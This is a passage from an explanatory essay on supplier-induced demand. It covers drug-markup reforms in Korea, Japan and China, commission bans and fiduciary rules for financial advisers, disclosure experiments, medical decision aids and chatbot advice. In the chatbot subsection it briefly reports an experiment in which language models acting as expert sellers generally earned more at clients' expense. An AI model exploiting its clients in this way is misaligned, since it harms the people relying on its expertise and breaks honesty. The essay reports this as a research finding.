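| Cost of drugs per episode of illness | 1,170 won (1999) | 1,308 won (2001) |
| High-price drugs as a share of clinics' outpatient prescriptions | 26% (2000) | 34% (2001) |
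| Insurance fees for outpatient care | 9.8 trillion won (1999) | 12.9 trillion won (2001) |

Doctors had moved from cheap domestic drugs to expensive brands. The reform removed their reason to prefer drugs with a large discount but gave them no reason to prefer cheap ones. Kim and Ruger add that foreign manufacturers gave doctors sizable non-cash benefits, so some doctors may still have gained from what they prescribed.

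The benefit to patients is uncertain. *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, a US government research summary, reports that doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics for viral illnesses, which antibiotics don't help. But Korean production and imports of antibiotics kept rising after the reform. The ban also took effect nationwide at once, so researchers had no unaffected region to compare with.

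The rise in total spending is weak evidence of inducement, since a 44% fee increase would raise spending even if doctors treated everyone as before. The hospitals' response is stronger evidence. Fees for insured services rose by up to 33% in clinics but fell by 2% in general hospitals, which therefore got little compensation for their lost drug profits. They turned to services that the national insurance didn't cover and whose prices it didn't control. These services' share of general hospitals' profits rose from 19% to 26%. An income effect would produce this pattern, though patients may also have wanted more of these services.

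### Japan's gradual separation

Japan introduced optional separation of prescribing and dispensing in the 1960s, according to *Influence of the Separation of Prescription and Dispensation of Medicine*, and has never forced doctors to stop dispensing. The government hoped separation would reduce duplicate prescriptions and weaken the financial motive to prescribe. It raised the fee for writing prescriptions filled at outside pharmacies and lowered the fee for dispensing in the clinic, so doctors who stopped selling drugs could make up some of the lost income.

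This avoided a confrontation like South Korea's, but it makes the effect on prescriptions and spending much harder to measure. Clinics chose whether and when to stop dispensing, and those that earned the least from drugs had the least reason to continue. Simply comparing clinics that stopped with those that continued would therefore make separation look more effective than it was. The fees for outside prescriptions also offset part of any saving on drugs. Iizuka's studies, published more than forty years after separation became optional, suggest that the profit margin still influenced doctors who continued to dispense.

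### China's markup ban as a test for inducement

The Chinese government let hospitals keep selling drugs but banned them from making a profit on most drugs. The ban began in 2009 with village clinics, township health centres and their urban equivalents. It began extending to county hospitals in 2012 and covered all public hospitals by 2017.

Fang and colleagues saw that this could separate doctors' influence from patients' demand. In their model, a doctor cares about the patient's health and the patient's bill, and also gives a weight α to the hospital's net income. The doctor adds drugs until the last unit improves the patient's health by an amount worth

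H_d = p − α(r − c)

Here p is what the patient pays for the unit, r is the price the hospital charges, and c is what the hospital paid for the drug. A doctor who gives some weight to income will prescribe a drug with a smaller benefit if it earns the hospital a profit. The ban sets r equal to c, so the last term disappears.

Suppose a drug costs the hospital 100 yuan, the hospital charges 115, and the patient pays 40% of the price. The ban cuts the patient's payment from 46 yuan to 40. The table shows the smallest health benefit, in yuan, for which the doctor would prescribe the drug.

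| Weight on income (α) | Before the ban | After the ban | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 40 | rises |
| 0.4 | 40 | 40 | stays the same |
| 1 | 31 | 40 | falls |

If doctors cared only about patients, they would prescribe more after the ban, because drugs had become cheaper for patients. In the model, drug use falls only if α is larger than the patient's share of the price. Other services then increase, because the model treats them as substitutes for drugs. A hospital that has lost its drug profits may press its doctors harder to bring in money, which raises α.

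After an ordinary fee cut, either doctors or patients could cause a rise in volume, but here the two explanations predict opposite changes. However, Fang and colleagues call demand partly induced whenever α is above zero. This is looser than McGuire's definition, because a doctor could give some weight to income and still sincerely believe that every prescription is right for the patient.

One study tested the prediction on 82,356 hospital admissions in a rural county in western China. The county's 18 township health centres lost the markup on drugs in October 2010, while the county hospitals kept it for three more years. Compared with the county hospitals, drug spending per admission at the township centres fell by 47%, and spending on everything else rose by 32%.

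Lower prices account for part of the fall in drug spending. Among drugs that doctors used both before and after the ban, the price and the quantity per visit each fell by about 16%. Spending on other services rose most where doctors have the most discretion. Spending on tests, nursing and beds rose by 25% to 42%, while spending on medical materials barely changed. Patients did not stay significantly longer, so some of the extra bed charges may have come more from billing than from additional care. Readmissions did not change either, which suggests that patients had not needed all of the drugs they used to receive.

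Fang and colleagues conclude that spending on other services almost fully replaced the lost drug spending, but their figures suggest a smaller offset. Before the ban, an average admission to a township centre cost 582 yuan for drugs and 457 yuan for everything else. A 47% fall in drug spending is about 274 yuan, and a 32% rise in other spending is about 146 yuan, slightly more than half as much. They estimated that total spending per admission fell by about 11%. This fall was not statistically significant, but it fits a partial offset at least as well as a complete one.

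The model also predicts that doctors will admit fewer patients, and admissions per doctor fell by about 30% relative to the county hospitals. Yet *Intended and Unintended Consequences of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy* (Yi and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed township health centres before and after the ban, found that inpatient care had doubled, apparently because the centres were supplying more of it. The two results are hard to reconcile, although the first measures change relative to nearby hospitals in a single county. If the second holds for most of the country, spending per admission greatly understates how much of their lost drug profit doctors made up from other care.

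### Where the lost profit went

Other Chinese studies found that providers recovered the money in other ways. Bingxiao Wu studied a rule that limited drugs to 45% of large hospitals' revenue. Doctors responded by cutting drug spending and increasing other spending, so the total barely changed. In Shandong province, Brian Chen, Tony Yang and Karen Eggleston followed 1,466 patients with high blood pressure or diabetes. When providers lost drug profits, these patients made more visits, and their total spending stayed the same.

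Ding, Liao and Qi (2025), in *Will Canceling Drug Price Markup Reduce Medical Expenses*, report that average spending per outpatient in urban public hospitals rose after the ban on drug markups. Spending on Western medicines fell, but spending on ready-made Chinese medicines rose by more, and spending on diagnosis and treatment also rose. The markup can't explain the switch to ready-made Chinese medicines, because the ban covered them too. Payments from manufacturers might explain it, or the preferences of doctors or patients.

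The ban did not cover the raw or processed herbs that patients brew as a medicinal tea, so hospitals could still add up to 25% to their price. In the year from March 2020, the pandemic reduced visits to township hospitals in two rural counties by 18%, which lowered the hospitals' revenue and probably their doctors' bonuses. Zhang (2025), in *Physician agency in China*, found that the odds of a prescription including these herbs rose to about 1.5 times their earlier level. The increase was largest among doctors who already prescribed them often. But even then only about 3% of visits led to such a prescription, and patients may have wanted more herbal medicine during the pandemic.

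Doctors did not bill self-paying patients for significantly more of other services, although these were the only other way to profit from them. Zhang suggests that doctors had little opportunity to do so, because township hospitals offer only consultations and basic tests, and many rural patients couldn't have afforded more. In Taiwan, where doctors also shifted only slightly to other services, the higher consultation fee may have left them with less income to recover.

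Removing the profit on one service therefore tends to move inducement elsewhere, but only if the doctor has another profitable service to recommend and someone will pay for it. In Zhang's study, by contrast, doctors had an incentive to spend less on insured patients, because each hospital received a fixed yearly budget for their outpatient care and could keep most of what it didn't spend, partly as bonuses for doctors. During the pandemic, these patients got fewer drugs per visit, and the insurer's average payment fell by about 5%. Zhang's data can't show whether they had been getting too many drugs before or were now getting too few.

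## Did banning commissions change what financial advisers recommend?

A commission gives a financial adviser much the same incentive that a drug markup gives a doctor. The client often pays nothing for the meeting, and the adviser earns money only if the client buys something. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia have banned many of these payments since about 2013, while other governments have tried disclosure or a legal duty to put the client first.

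### How a commission rewards one recommendation

Suppose a client has $100,000 to invest for ten years. Two funds hold similar shares, which grow by 6% a year before fees. Fund B charges a higher fee than Fund A and pays half of it to the adviser.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual charge | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Adviser's share of the charge | none | 0.75% |
| Client's savings after ten years | $170,800 | $155,300 |
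| Adviser's total commission | $0 | $9,200 |

An adviser who recommends Fund B earns $9,200 and costs the client $15,500. The client may not notice, because the fund deducts its charge from the returns instead of sending a bill.

If the adviser charged the client $3,000 for the advice instead, he would earn the same from either fund. This is the equal markup in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, and a commission ban is meant to impose it by law. But the ban only works if the new fee doesn't depend on the advice, and many advisers charge a percentage of the money they manage. An adviser who charges 1% a year loses $500 a year if a client withdraws $50,000 to pay off a mortgage, even if that is the best use of the money.

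### What advisers told undercover clients

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to American financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that was profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others, such as a portfolio of very cheap index funds, ran against the advisers' interests. The advisers failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced the profitable ones. They also pushed higher-fee actively managed funds on clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio and would probably have done better without the advice.

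This looks like inducement, but the advisers may have believed what they said. The Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves would presumably have given the same advice.

It is also hard to prove that a fund is wrong for a particular client. The European Commission paid for 1,200 undercover visits to advisers in 27 countries, and the resulting report classed nearly 60% of the advice as unsuitable. But the report counted any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky, although most economists think a long-term investor should own some shares.

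*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) avoided this problem by studying life insurance in India, where whole life and endowment policies are common but plainly worse than term insurance. Term insurance pays out only if the client dies within a set period. The other policies also include savings, but on poor terms.

In an earlier draft, Anagol and colleagues compared two policies from the same insurer. A ten-year endowment policy cost 15,140 rupees a year and paid 137,782 rupees if the client survived, or a little over 200,000 if he died. A term policy cost 3,409 rupees a year and paid 2,050,000 on death. A client who bought the term policy and put the remaining 11,731 rupees a year into government savings certificates at 8% would have 169,942 rupees after ten years, 23% more than the endowment policy paid, and about ten times as much cover.

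The agent would earn much less from selling the term policy. One Indian bank's agreement with an insurer capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for policies with savings and 25% for term policies. At those rates, the agent would earn about 5,300 rupees in the first year from the endowment policy and 850 from the term policy.

In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent recommended a whole life or endowment policy. Even when the researchers had the auditors say that they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank, only 9% of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, 5% of agents recommended only term insurance to clients who needed it, and 74% recommended only whole life.

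Commissions weren't the only thing that shaped the agents' advice. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance if the client needed cheap cover, and 10 points more likely if the client merely said he had heard it was good. They went along with what clients said even when the client was wrong and the more suitable product would have paid a higher commission. Contradicting a client might lose the sale, so the agents were partly giving in to demand. A follow-up survey also examined how far the agents' limited knowledge of the products explained their advice. Banning commissions won't make an agent who doesn't understand term insurance recommend it more often.

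Competition improved the advice a little. Some auditors who needed term insurance but leaned towards whole life said they had already spoken to another agent. The agents who heard this were about 10% more likely to include term insurance in their advice, but no more likely to recommend it alone.

The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani argue that commissions can encourage advisers to learn which clients a product suits. Commissions also reward agents for persuading people to buy life insurance they might otherwise put off. Even a bad policy may leave a family better off than having none, but the Indian study did not measure this benefit.

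### The bans in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia

The three bans cover different products:

| Country | Start of the ban | Commissions still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | End of 2012 | Life insurance with no investment element |
| Netherlands | 2013 for mortgages, pensions and life insurance; 2014 for investments | Most other insurance, such as car insurance |
| Australia | July 2013 | Life insurance, up to a cap; many existing contracts until 2021 |

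The British ban was part of the Retail Distribution Review, which also required advisers to have better qualifications. Advisers now have to agree a fee with the client. The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the changes for the regulator in 2014 and found that sales had shifted from products that used to pay high commissions to those that had paid little or nothing. This shift would be expected if commissions had been distorting advice. Product charges had also fallen by at least as much as the old commissions, although some clients were paying more for advice.

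This is the best evidence that a ban changes recommendations, but it only compares recommendations before and after the ban. As with South Korea's drug reform, there was no unaffected region to use as a control. Better-qualified advisers might have moved away from the old products anyway.

The Dutch ban is broader, because it also applies to investors who buy without advice. The finance ministry's 2018 evaluation was favourable and concluded that advice had become less focused on selling products. It also found that many people were unwilling to pay what advice costs. The Dutch evidence has the same weakness as the British evidence.

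Australia's ban left a large gap. Banks could no longer take commissions for selling other companies' funds, but they could still employ advisers to recommend their own. In 2018 the regulator, ASIC, published a review of advice at the country's five largest banking and wealth management groups. The groups' own products made up only 21% of their advisers' approved lists but received 68% of clients' money. ASIC also examined files in which advisers had moved clients into the group's own pension products. In 75% of these files, the adviser had not shown that the advice was in the client's best interests, and 10% of the clients were likely to end up significantly worse off.

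The Australian law also required advisers to act in their clients' best interests, so they had apparently been neglecting those interests for years. The exemption resembles the Stark law's exception for a doctor's own practice.

### Do bans leave small savers without advice?

The most common objection to a ban is that people with little money can't or won't pay a fee. Suppose it costs an adviser £1,000 to advise a new client properly. A fee covering that cost would take 1% of a client's savings if they had £100,000, but 10% if they had £10,000. A 3% commission on £10,000 would bring in only £300, but an adviser who earned large commissions from richer clients could afford to see some poorer ones at a loss.

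Some British evidence supports the objection. According to the *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the British Treasury and the regulator, the share of advice firms that asked for at least £100,000 in savings rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. About two-thirds of retail investment sales were made without advice, compared with about 40% before the ban. Several large banks had also stopped advising ordinary customers, though they had other reasons to do so, including fines for bad advice. But the regulator's surveys found that the share of adults who had taken regulated financial advice in the past year rose from 6% in 2017 to 9% in 2024, so access doesn't seem to have kept shrinking.

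The number of financial advisers in Australia fell from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to fewer than 16,000 five years later. Most of this fall came long after the ban, when the government introduced exams and degree requirements and the big banks were leaving the business.

Losing access to advice harms clients only if the advice was better than what they would have done without it. John Chalmers and Jonathan Reuter tested this in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (2020), using a retirement plan for university employees in Oregon. New members could at first choose a provider whose brokers gave advice and earned commissions, but later members could not. Without brokers, the inexperienced employees who would have been most likely to use one chose target-date funds more often. These funds hold a ready-made mix of shares and bonds and reduce the risk as retirement approaches.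 The brokers' clients got lower returns than such funds would have given them at similar risk, partly because they paid about 0.9% a year in broker fees.

This answers the objection well where a sensible default is available, as it often is in a workplace pension. It doesn't help someone who keeps all his savings in a bank account and has nobody to suggest anything else.

### A legal duty to put the client first

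A fiduciary duty requires an adviser to act in the client's interest. It allows commissions, but an adviser must be able to justify recommending an expensive product. In the United States this duty covers only some advisers, and researchers have used annuities to study the effect of extending it to more of them.

A variable annuity is a retirement product that combines investments with insurance. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales of variable annuities are four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. Commissions ranged from nothing to over 10% of what the client paid in. Egan and colleagues also found that brokers earned more for selling worse annuities, meaning those with higher expenses and more complaints.

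In April 2015 the US Labor Department proposed to make brokers fiduciaries when they advise on retirement accounts. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, and sales of all variable annuities fell from $32 billion to $26 billion. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports these figures from a study by Egan and colleagues. According to the study, insurers also began to offer relatively more low-expense products.

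All of this happened before the rule came into force, so brokers and insurers evidently changed their behaviour in anticipation. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. The sales figures don't show what happened to the other $6 billion, and some savers may have bought another high-commission product, or nothing. Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off overall, but the estimate depends on their model of the market.

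In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) compared American states whose courts already impose a fiduciary duty on brokers with states whose courts don't. Using records of individual annuity sales, they found that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On $100,000 that would otherwise earn 5% a year, this is worth about $3,900 after ten years. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%, so the objection about access applies here too.

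Opponents of fiduciary duty say it raises firms' fixed costs, such as paperwork and compliance staff, without improving advice. Supporters say it makes bad advice more expensive for firms, for instance because clients can sue. Either effect could explain fewer firms and higher returns, since higher fixed costs might drive out the firms that gave the worst advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues used a model to separate the two effects and found that both mattered. In their simulations, a stricter duty always improved advice further, but left fewer firms.

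The Australian files suggest that the wording of the duty may matter less than whether anyone checks that advisers follow it. In American states with a fiduciary duty, clients can sue a broker, but a client who doesn't know the advice was bad has no reason to.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is cheaper than a ban and leaves clients free to pay for advice however they like. In theory, a client who knows about the commission will allow for it when weighing the advice.

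Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effects of disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Others could examine the jar closely and advise them. The researchers paid some advisers more when their client's guess was accurate and others more when it was high. They told only some of the second group's clients about this incentive.

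| How the adviser earned money | Average value the adviser suggested |
|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | about $16 |
| From high guesses, not disclosed | about $20 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | about $24 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the bias. Clients discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than clients whose advisers had not disclosed the conflict. The researchers suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected clients to discount the advice and tried to make up for it, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead a client who had been warned.

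Later experiments have had mixed results. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013), by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, found neither harm nor benefit from disclosure. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that clients trusted the advice less after disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure was weaker when clients could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, and their advice improved. Disclosure may therefore work better by embarrassing advisers into giving up commissions than by warning clients about them.

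Real advisers can also avoid a disclosure rule by recommending something else. From July 2010, Indian insurance agents had to disclose their commission on policies that invest the client's money in shares. Anagol and colleagues sent auditors to agents just before and after the change. Agents became much less likely to recommend these policies and instead recommended whole life insurance, which paid higher commissions that they didn't have to disclose. Chinese hospitals made a similar switch when they lost the markup on drugs. A rule that covered every product would have stopped agents from avoiding disclosure this way, though the jar experiment suggests that it might not have improved the advice.

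### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has repeatedly considered banning commissions and backed away. In 2023 the European Commission proposed to ban them only on sales without advice and, as Investment Officer reported, gave the industry three years to improve before it would reconsider a full ban. National governments then removed the partial ban, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*. A deal in December 2025 instead included a new test for commissions and a requirement that products offer value for money (A&O Shearman, *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*). Under the deal, countries such as the Netherlands could keep their own bans.

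In November 2026 the European Parliament unexpectedly rejected this deal by 300 votes to 286, but separately approved new information sheets for investors. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* reports that most of the opposition came from the left, the Greens and the Social Democrats. René Repasi, who leads the German Social Democrats there, complained that the deal would give savers too much information and lacked a commission ban. Markus Ferber, a conservative, objected to more layers of regulation. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, attributes the rejection more to fund managers, whose trade association had asked members to vote against the deal. The investors' group BETTER FINANCE thought even the weakened deal was better than the existing rules. National governments could still negotiate changes to the text, but before the vote the law firm Linklaters expected most of the new rules to apply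 only from about 2029.

Britain has kept its ban and is trying to help people who can't afford full advice. The regulator scheduled a scheme called targeted support to begin in April 2026. Under it, a firm can make a suggestion designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, such as those with large cash savings, without examining each person's finances in full. This should be much cheaper than individual advice. But a firm that suggests its own products will still profit when clients follow the suggestion, which was the problem in Australia.

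The Australian government also wants cheaper advice. In December 2023 it announced plans for a new class of adviser with lower qualifications, who would mostly work for banks, insurers and pension funds and could not charge fees or take commissions. Their employers could still profit from what they recommend, so the plan relies heavily on the duty to the client.

In the United States, the Labor Department issued another fiduciary rule for retirement advice in 2024. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it before it took effect, and the department dropped its appeal in late 2025. Brokers who sell securities can still earn commissions, but they have to follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2019 Regulation Best Interest, which, as Bhattacharya and colleagues describe it, forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the investor's.

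## Do better-informed clients choose differently?

A client who learns about an adviser's commission still doesn't know whether the advice is good. A more direct remedy is to give the client some of the expert's knowledge. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in medicine, with leaflets, videos and websites that help patients choose a treatment.

For example, someone with severe knee arthritis can have the joint replaced or try to manage with exercise, weight loss and painkillers. A new knee relieves pain for many people, but recovery takes about three months and the joint lasts 10 to 20 years. About 12% of patients are dissatisfied with a total knee replacement, according to *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The best choice depends on how much the pain limits the patient's life and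 how the patient feels about surgery, so this is preference-sensitive care in Wennberg's sense.

In shared decision-making, the doctor explains the options and their risks, the patient explains what matters most, and they choose together. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* defines a decision aid as a tool that sets out the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. It should supplement this conversation, not replace it. *Patient, surgeon, and healthcare purchaser views on the use of decision and communication aids* points out that, unlike an ordinary hospital leaflet, an aid always covers the option of having no further treatment.

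A widely used American aid for knee arthritis consists of a 44-minute video and a booklet. It includes interviews with patients who had surgery and others who didn't (*Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*). Pedersen and colleagues' Danish booklet has cards listing the pros and cons of each option, along with simple statistics such as how long artificial joints last.

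### What decision aids change

The largest review of the evidence, by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Patients who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 20 out of 100 patients would do so without an aid, about 35 would with one. The result for choices is less certain because it comes from only 21 of the trials.

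The effect on surgery is smaller and has shrunk as evidence has accumulated. In the 2014 edition of the review, patients with a decision aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery. In the 2017 edition, they were 14% less likely, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 25%. That reduction was statistically significant only when the reviewers left out one of the 18 studies.

If patients given a decision aid chose surgery less often, that wouldn't prove that surgeons had been inducing demand, because the aid may also correct the advice of a surgeon who sincerely overrates an operation.

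### Group Health's hip and knee patients

The best-known result in favour of decision aids comes from Group Health, a non-profit health system in the north-western United States that insured and treated its members. In 2009 it began giving video aids to patients who were considering any of several elective operations. David Arterburn and colleagues studied 9,515 patients with hip or knee arthritis. They compared patients who saw an orthopaedic specialist between January 2009 and July 2010 with similar patients from 2007 and 2008.

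The Commonwealth Fund's *Introducing Decision Aids at Group Health* (2012) found 38% fewer knee replacements and 26% fewer hip replacements within six months, after adjusting for age, severity and other factors. The cost of care fell by 12% for knee patients and 21% for hip patients.

However, only 28% of eligible knee patients and 41% of eligible hip patients got the aid, according to a government review reported by Fierce Healthcare. If the knee patients who got it would otherwise have had surgery as often as the rest, operations would have fallen by only 28%, not 38%, even if all of them had refused surgery. The clinics may have given the aid mainly to patients who were heading for surgery, but something else probably changed too.

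The surgeons may have changed how they practised. In Group Health Research Institute's *Introducing decision aids may lower surgery for arthritis* (2012), the system's managers say that doctors and staff also watched the videos, and credit this with making care more centred on the patient. Or people may have put off operations because of the recession, whose sharpest phase came in autumn 2008, between the two periods. A before-and-after comparison without a control group from the same years can't separate these explanations.

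Group Health's doctors also earned a salary, with no bonus for doing more procedures. A surgeon who loses a fee when a patient declines an operation might present the same video less enthusiastically.

### Studies that found no fall

Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing different years. A trial by Kevin Bozic and colleagues, which used a video by the makers of Group Health's, found no significant difference in how many patients chose surgery. *Impact of patient decision aids on appropriate and timely access* (2016) randomised 343 patients. Those in the aid group, whose preferences were also reported to the surgeon, had slightly fewer operations, but the difference could be due to chance.

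In Pedersen and colleagues' trial, ten Danish surgeons used a decision aid during consultations and ten others carried on as usual. At first, the surgeons with the aid scheduled 62% of their patients for surgery, while the others scheduled 84%. By six months the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant, so the aid may have delayed more operations than it prevented. The same could be true at Group Health, where researchers also counted operations for only six months.

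In *The Impact Of Decision Aids On Adults Considering Hip Or Knee Surgery* (Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020), patients who used an aid had more surgery than those who didn't. The study covered ten American health systems that introduced aids from one of Group Health's suppliers between 2012 and 2015, and compared 1,643 users with 4,108 non-users. After adjustment, users had 1.8 times the odds of a knee replacement and 2.6 times the odds of a hip replacement.

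| Study | Had surgery, with the aid | Had surgery, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 trial, hip or knee | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, hip or knee | 79% | 88% |
| Hurley and colleagues, knee, unadjusted | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Hurley and colleagues, hip, unadjusted | 53.9% | 29.1% |

The aid probably didn't cause most of this increase. Each system decided which patients to show it to, and some may have picked those who were already good candidates for surgery. The study also counted only patients who filled in surveys before and after the visit, and patients keen on an operation may be more willing to do that. Still, the study shows that health systems can introduce decision aids without any visible drop in operations. The practices charged for each operation, whereas Group Health's surgeons were salaried.

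Together, the trials suggest that decision aids for hip and knee patients reduce surgery slightly, if at all. The large fall in surgery at Group Health is probably a poor guide to what other health systems should expect.

### Why fewer operations is the wrong target

A decision aid can help many patients without changing the number of operations. Suppose surgeons operate on 60 of every 100 patients, but 20 of those 60 would have declined if they had understood the risks. Of the 40 patients who did not have surgery, 20 would have wanted it. With a perfect aid, the surgeons would still perform 60 operations, but 40 patients would get a treatment that suited them better.

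Some groups may also be getting too little surgery. In Hurley and colleagues' data, Black patients' odds of having a knee replacement were about half those of white patients. Ibrahim and colleagues showed some of 336 Black Americans with arthritic knees a 40-minute video on the risks and benefits of surgery. HealthDay (2016) reports that 14.9% of those offered the video had a knee replacement, compared with 7.7% of the others. The number of operations prevented is therefore a poor measure of how well such a video informs patients. In some studies, doctors, who are presumably the best-informed patients, also had more surgery than other people.

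A better measure is whether patients understand the choice and get what they want. Pedersen and colleagues tested patients with questions such as how many people out of 100 have less pain after a hip replacement. They counted a decision as good if the patient scored above 60% and received the treatment they preferred. The aid made no difference: 43% of decisions were good with it and 44% without it, even though consultations with the aid took about four minutes longer. In the 2016 trial, which used a different aid, good decisions rose from 44.5% to 56.1%, a borderline statistically significant result.

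The trials may differ in who controlled the aid. In the Danish trial, the surgeons, who had three hours of training, brought out the cards when they thought it was appropriate, and patients weren't meant to read the booklet by themselves. This gave the surgeons control over information that was supposed to balance their own influence.

### Who writes the aid, and who makes doctors use it?

The organizations that produce decision aids can have a financial interest in what patients choose. A non-profit foundation developed Group Health's videos with Health Dialog, a company that sells services to insurers and other payers to improve care and lower its cost. Both also helped pay for introducing the videos at Group Health, though not for the main study. A payer saves money when a patient declines a knee replacement, while a company that makes artificial knees loses a sale. Either could produce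 an aid that is factually correct but slanted in its emphasis. Patients would find the slant hard to notice because they lack the medical knowledge that the aid is meant to provide.

Washington State has tried to address both problems. A 2007 law gives doctors who use a decision aid that meets its standards stronger protection against claims that they failed to inform a patient, and the state now certifies aids itself. Group Health, which was based in Washington, introduced its aids two years after the law passed. But its managers were already convinced that aids were good for patients, so its results don't show how the law would affect reluctant doctors.

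Medicare requires shared decision-making in a few cases: before lung cancer screening, before implanting some defibrillators, and before a procedure for an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. But requiring a conversation doesn't ensure that it is a good one. In 2018, Alison Brenner and colleagues analysed recordings of 14 conversations between doctors and patients about lung cancer screening. The doctors all recommended screening, spent an average of one minute discussing it, and hardly mentioned its harms.

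In 2014 the consultancy Avalere Health forecast that a broader policy would save Medicare $9.3 billion over ten years, about four-fifths of it from hip and knee patients (*Estimated Impact of Decision Aids*, 2014). The later studies of hip and knee operations give little reason to expect savings on that scale.

### Clients who look up the answer themselves

Most clients don't get a decision aid, but they can search the internet before they see an expert. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether this helps by taking laptops to German computer repair shops. They had slightly loosened the memory modules, so the laptops beeped and wouldn't start. A technician who opened the case could see the problem at once and only had to push the modules back in.

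Several websites explain what such beeps mean. For these laptops, one site suggested the memory as the most likely cause and the main board as the second most likely. Some customers told the shop nothing about the cause, while others passed on a correct or an incorrect guess. Another group mentioned no cause but set a price limit that matched one of the guesses. The limit for the correct guess was 50 euros.

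Correct guesses didn't lower the average price much, but incorrect ones raised it substantially. Similarly, the low price limit barely lowered the average bill, while the high limit more than doubled it, although the bill was still far below the limit. Perhaps the shops took a wrong guess as a sign that the customer expected to pay a lot and wouldn't notice unnecessary work. Customers can't tell beforehand whether their guess is right, so on average they do better not to mention it.

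Gottschalk and colleagues' study of Swiss dentists found a similar result. In one version, the patient mentioned that he had put his x-ray on a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. Unnecessary treatment fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant.

Online ratings were more useful. In a second round of the computer experiment, shops with better ratings charged less for the same repair. This is surprising because customers can't tell whether they have been overcharged, and reviewers mostly wrote about friendliness and whether the computer worked afterwards. Apparently, shops that are friendly and fix the computer also tend to charge more honestly. But this held only for reviews that the website Yelp considered reliable. Among the reviews it had filtered out, better ratings went with higher prices, as one would expect if some shops had written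 their own reviews.

Ratings help customers find an honest shop, but they don't necessarily make shops honest. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite Henry Schneider's study of American garages, in which he found hardly any evidence that mechanics behaved better when their reputation was at stake.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of searching the web. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites industry surveys in which 62% to 74% of younger American adults used generative AI to manage their finances. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and apply general facts to one person's situation.

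People who consult a chatbot don't necessarily end up well informed. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. When the researchers gave chatbots the full descriptions, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases. They did no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a web search, either at naming a condition or at deciding whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones are much more capable, but part of the problem was that people left out important details, which a better model can only partly make up for.

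A client who tells a repair shop what a chatbot suggested is in much the same position as the customers in Kerschbamer and colleagues' experiment. A better chatbot will make fewer wrong guesses, so repeating its guess to the shop should be less risky. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that even a correct guess will lower the bill by much. The chatbot may be more useful beforehand, for instance to find a shop with reliable reviews or to prepare questions about the alternatives for a consultation.

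A chatbot can be an independent check on a seller only if it isn't also the seller. Erlei had people play Dulleck and Kerschbamer's market game with language models as the expert sellers. Without liability, clients were less willing to approach these sellers than human ones, and the models generally earned more than human experts at the clients' expense. When human sellers could choose the model's goals and clients could see that choice, the market worked much better, because clients went to sellers whose models aimed to benefit both sides.

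## Does review by a second expert prevent unnecessary procedures?

A client who can't judge an expert's advice can ask another expert to judge it. In the 1970s American unions and insurers began paying for second opinions before surgery, and some later made them compulsory. These programmes usually barred the second surgeon from performing the operation, so that the surgeon had nothing to gain by recommending it.

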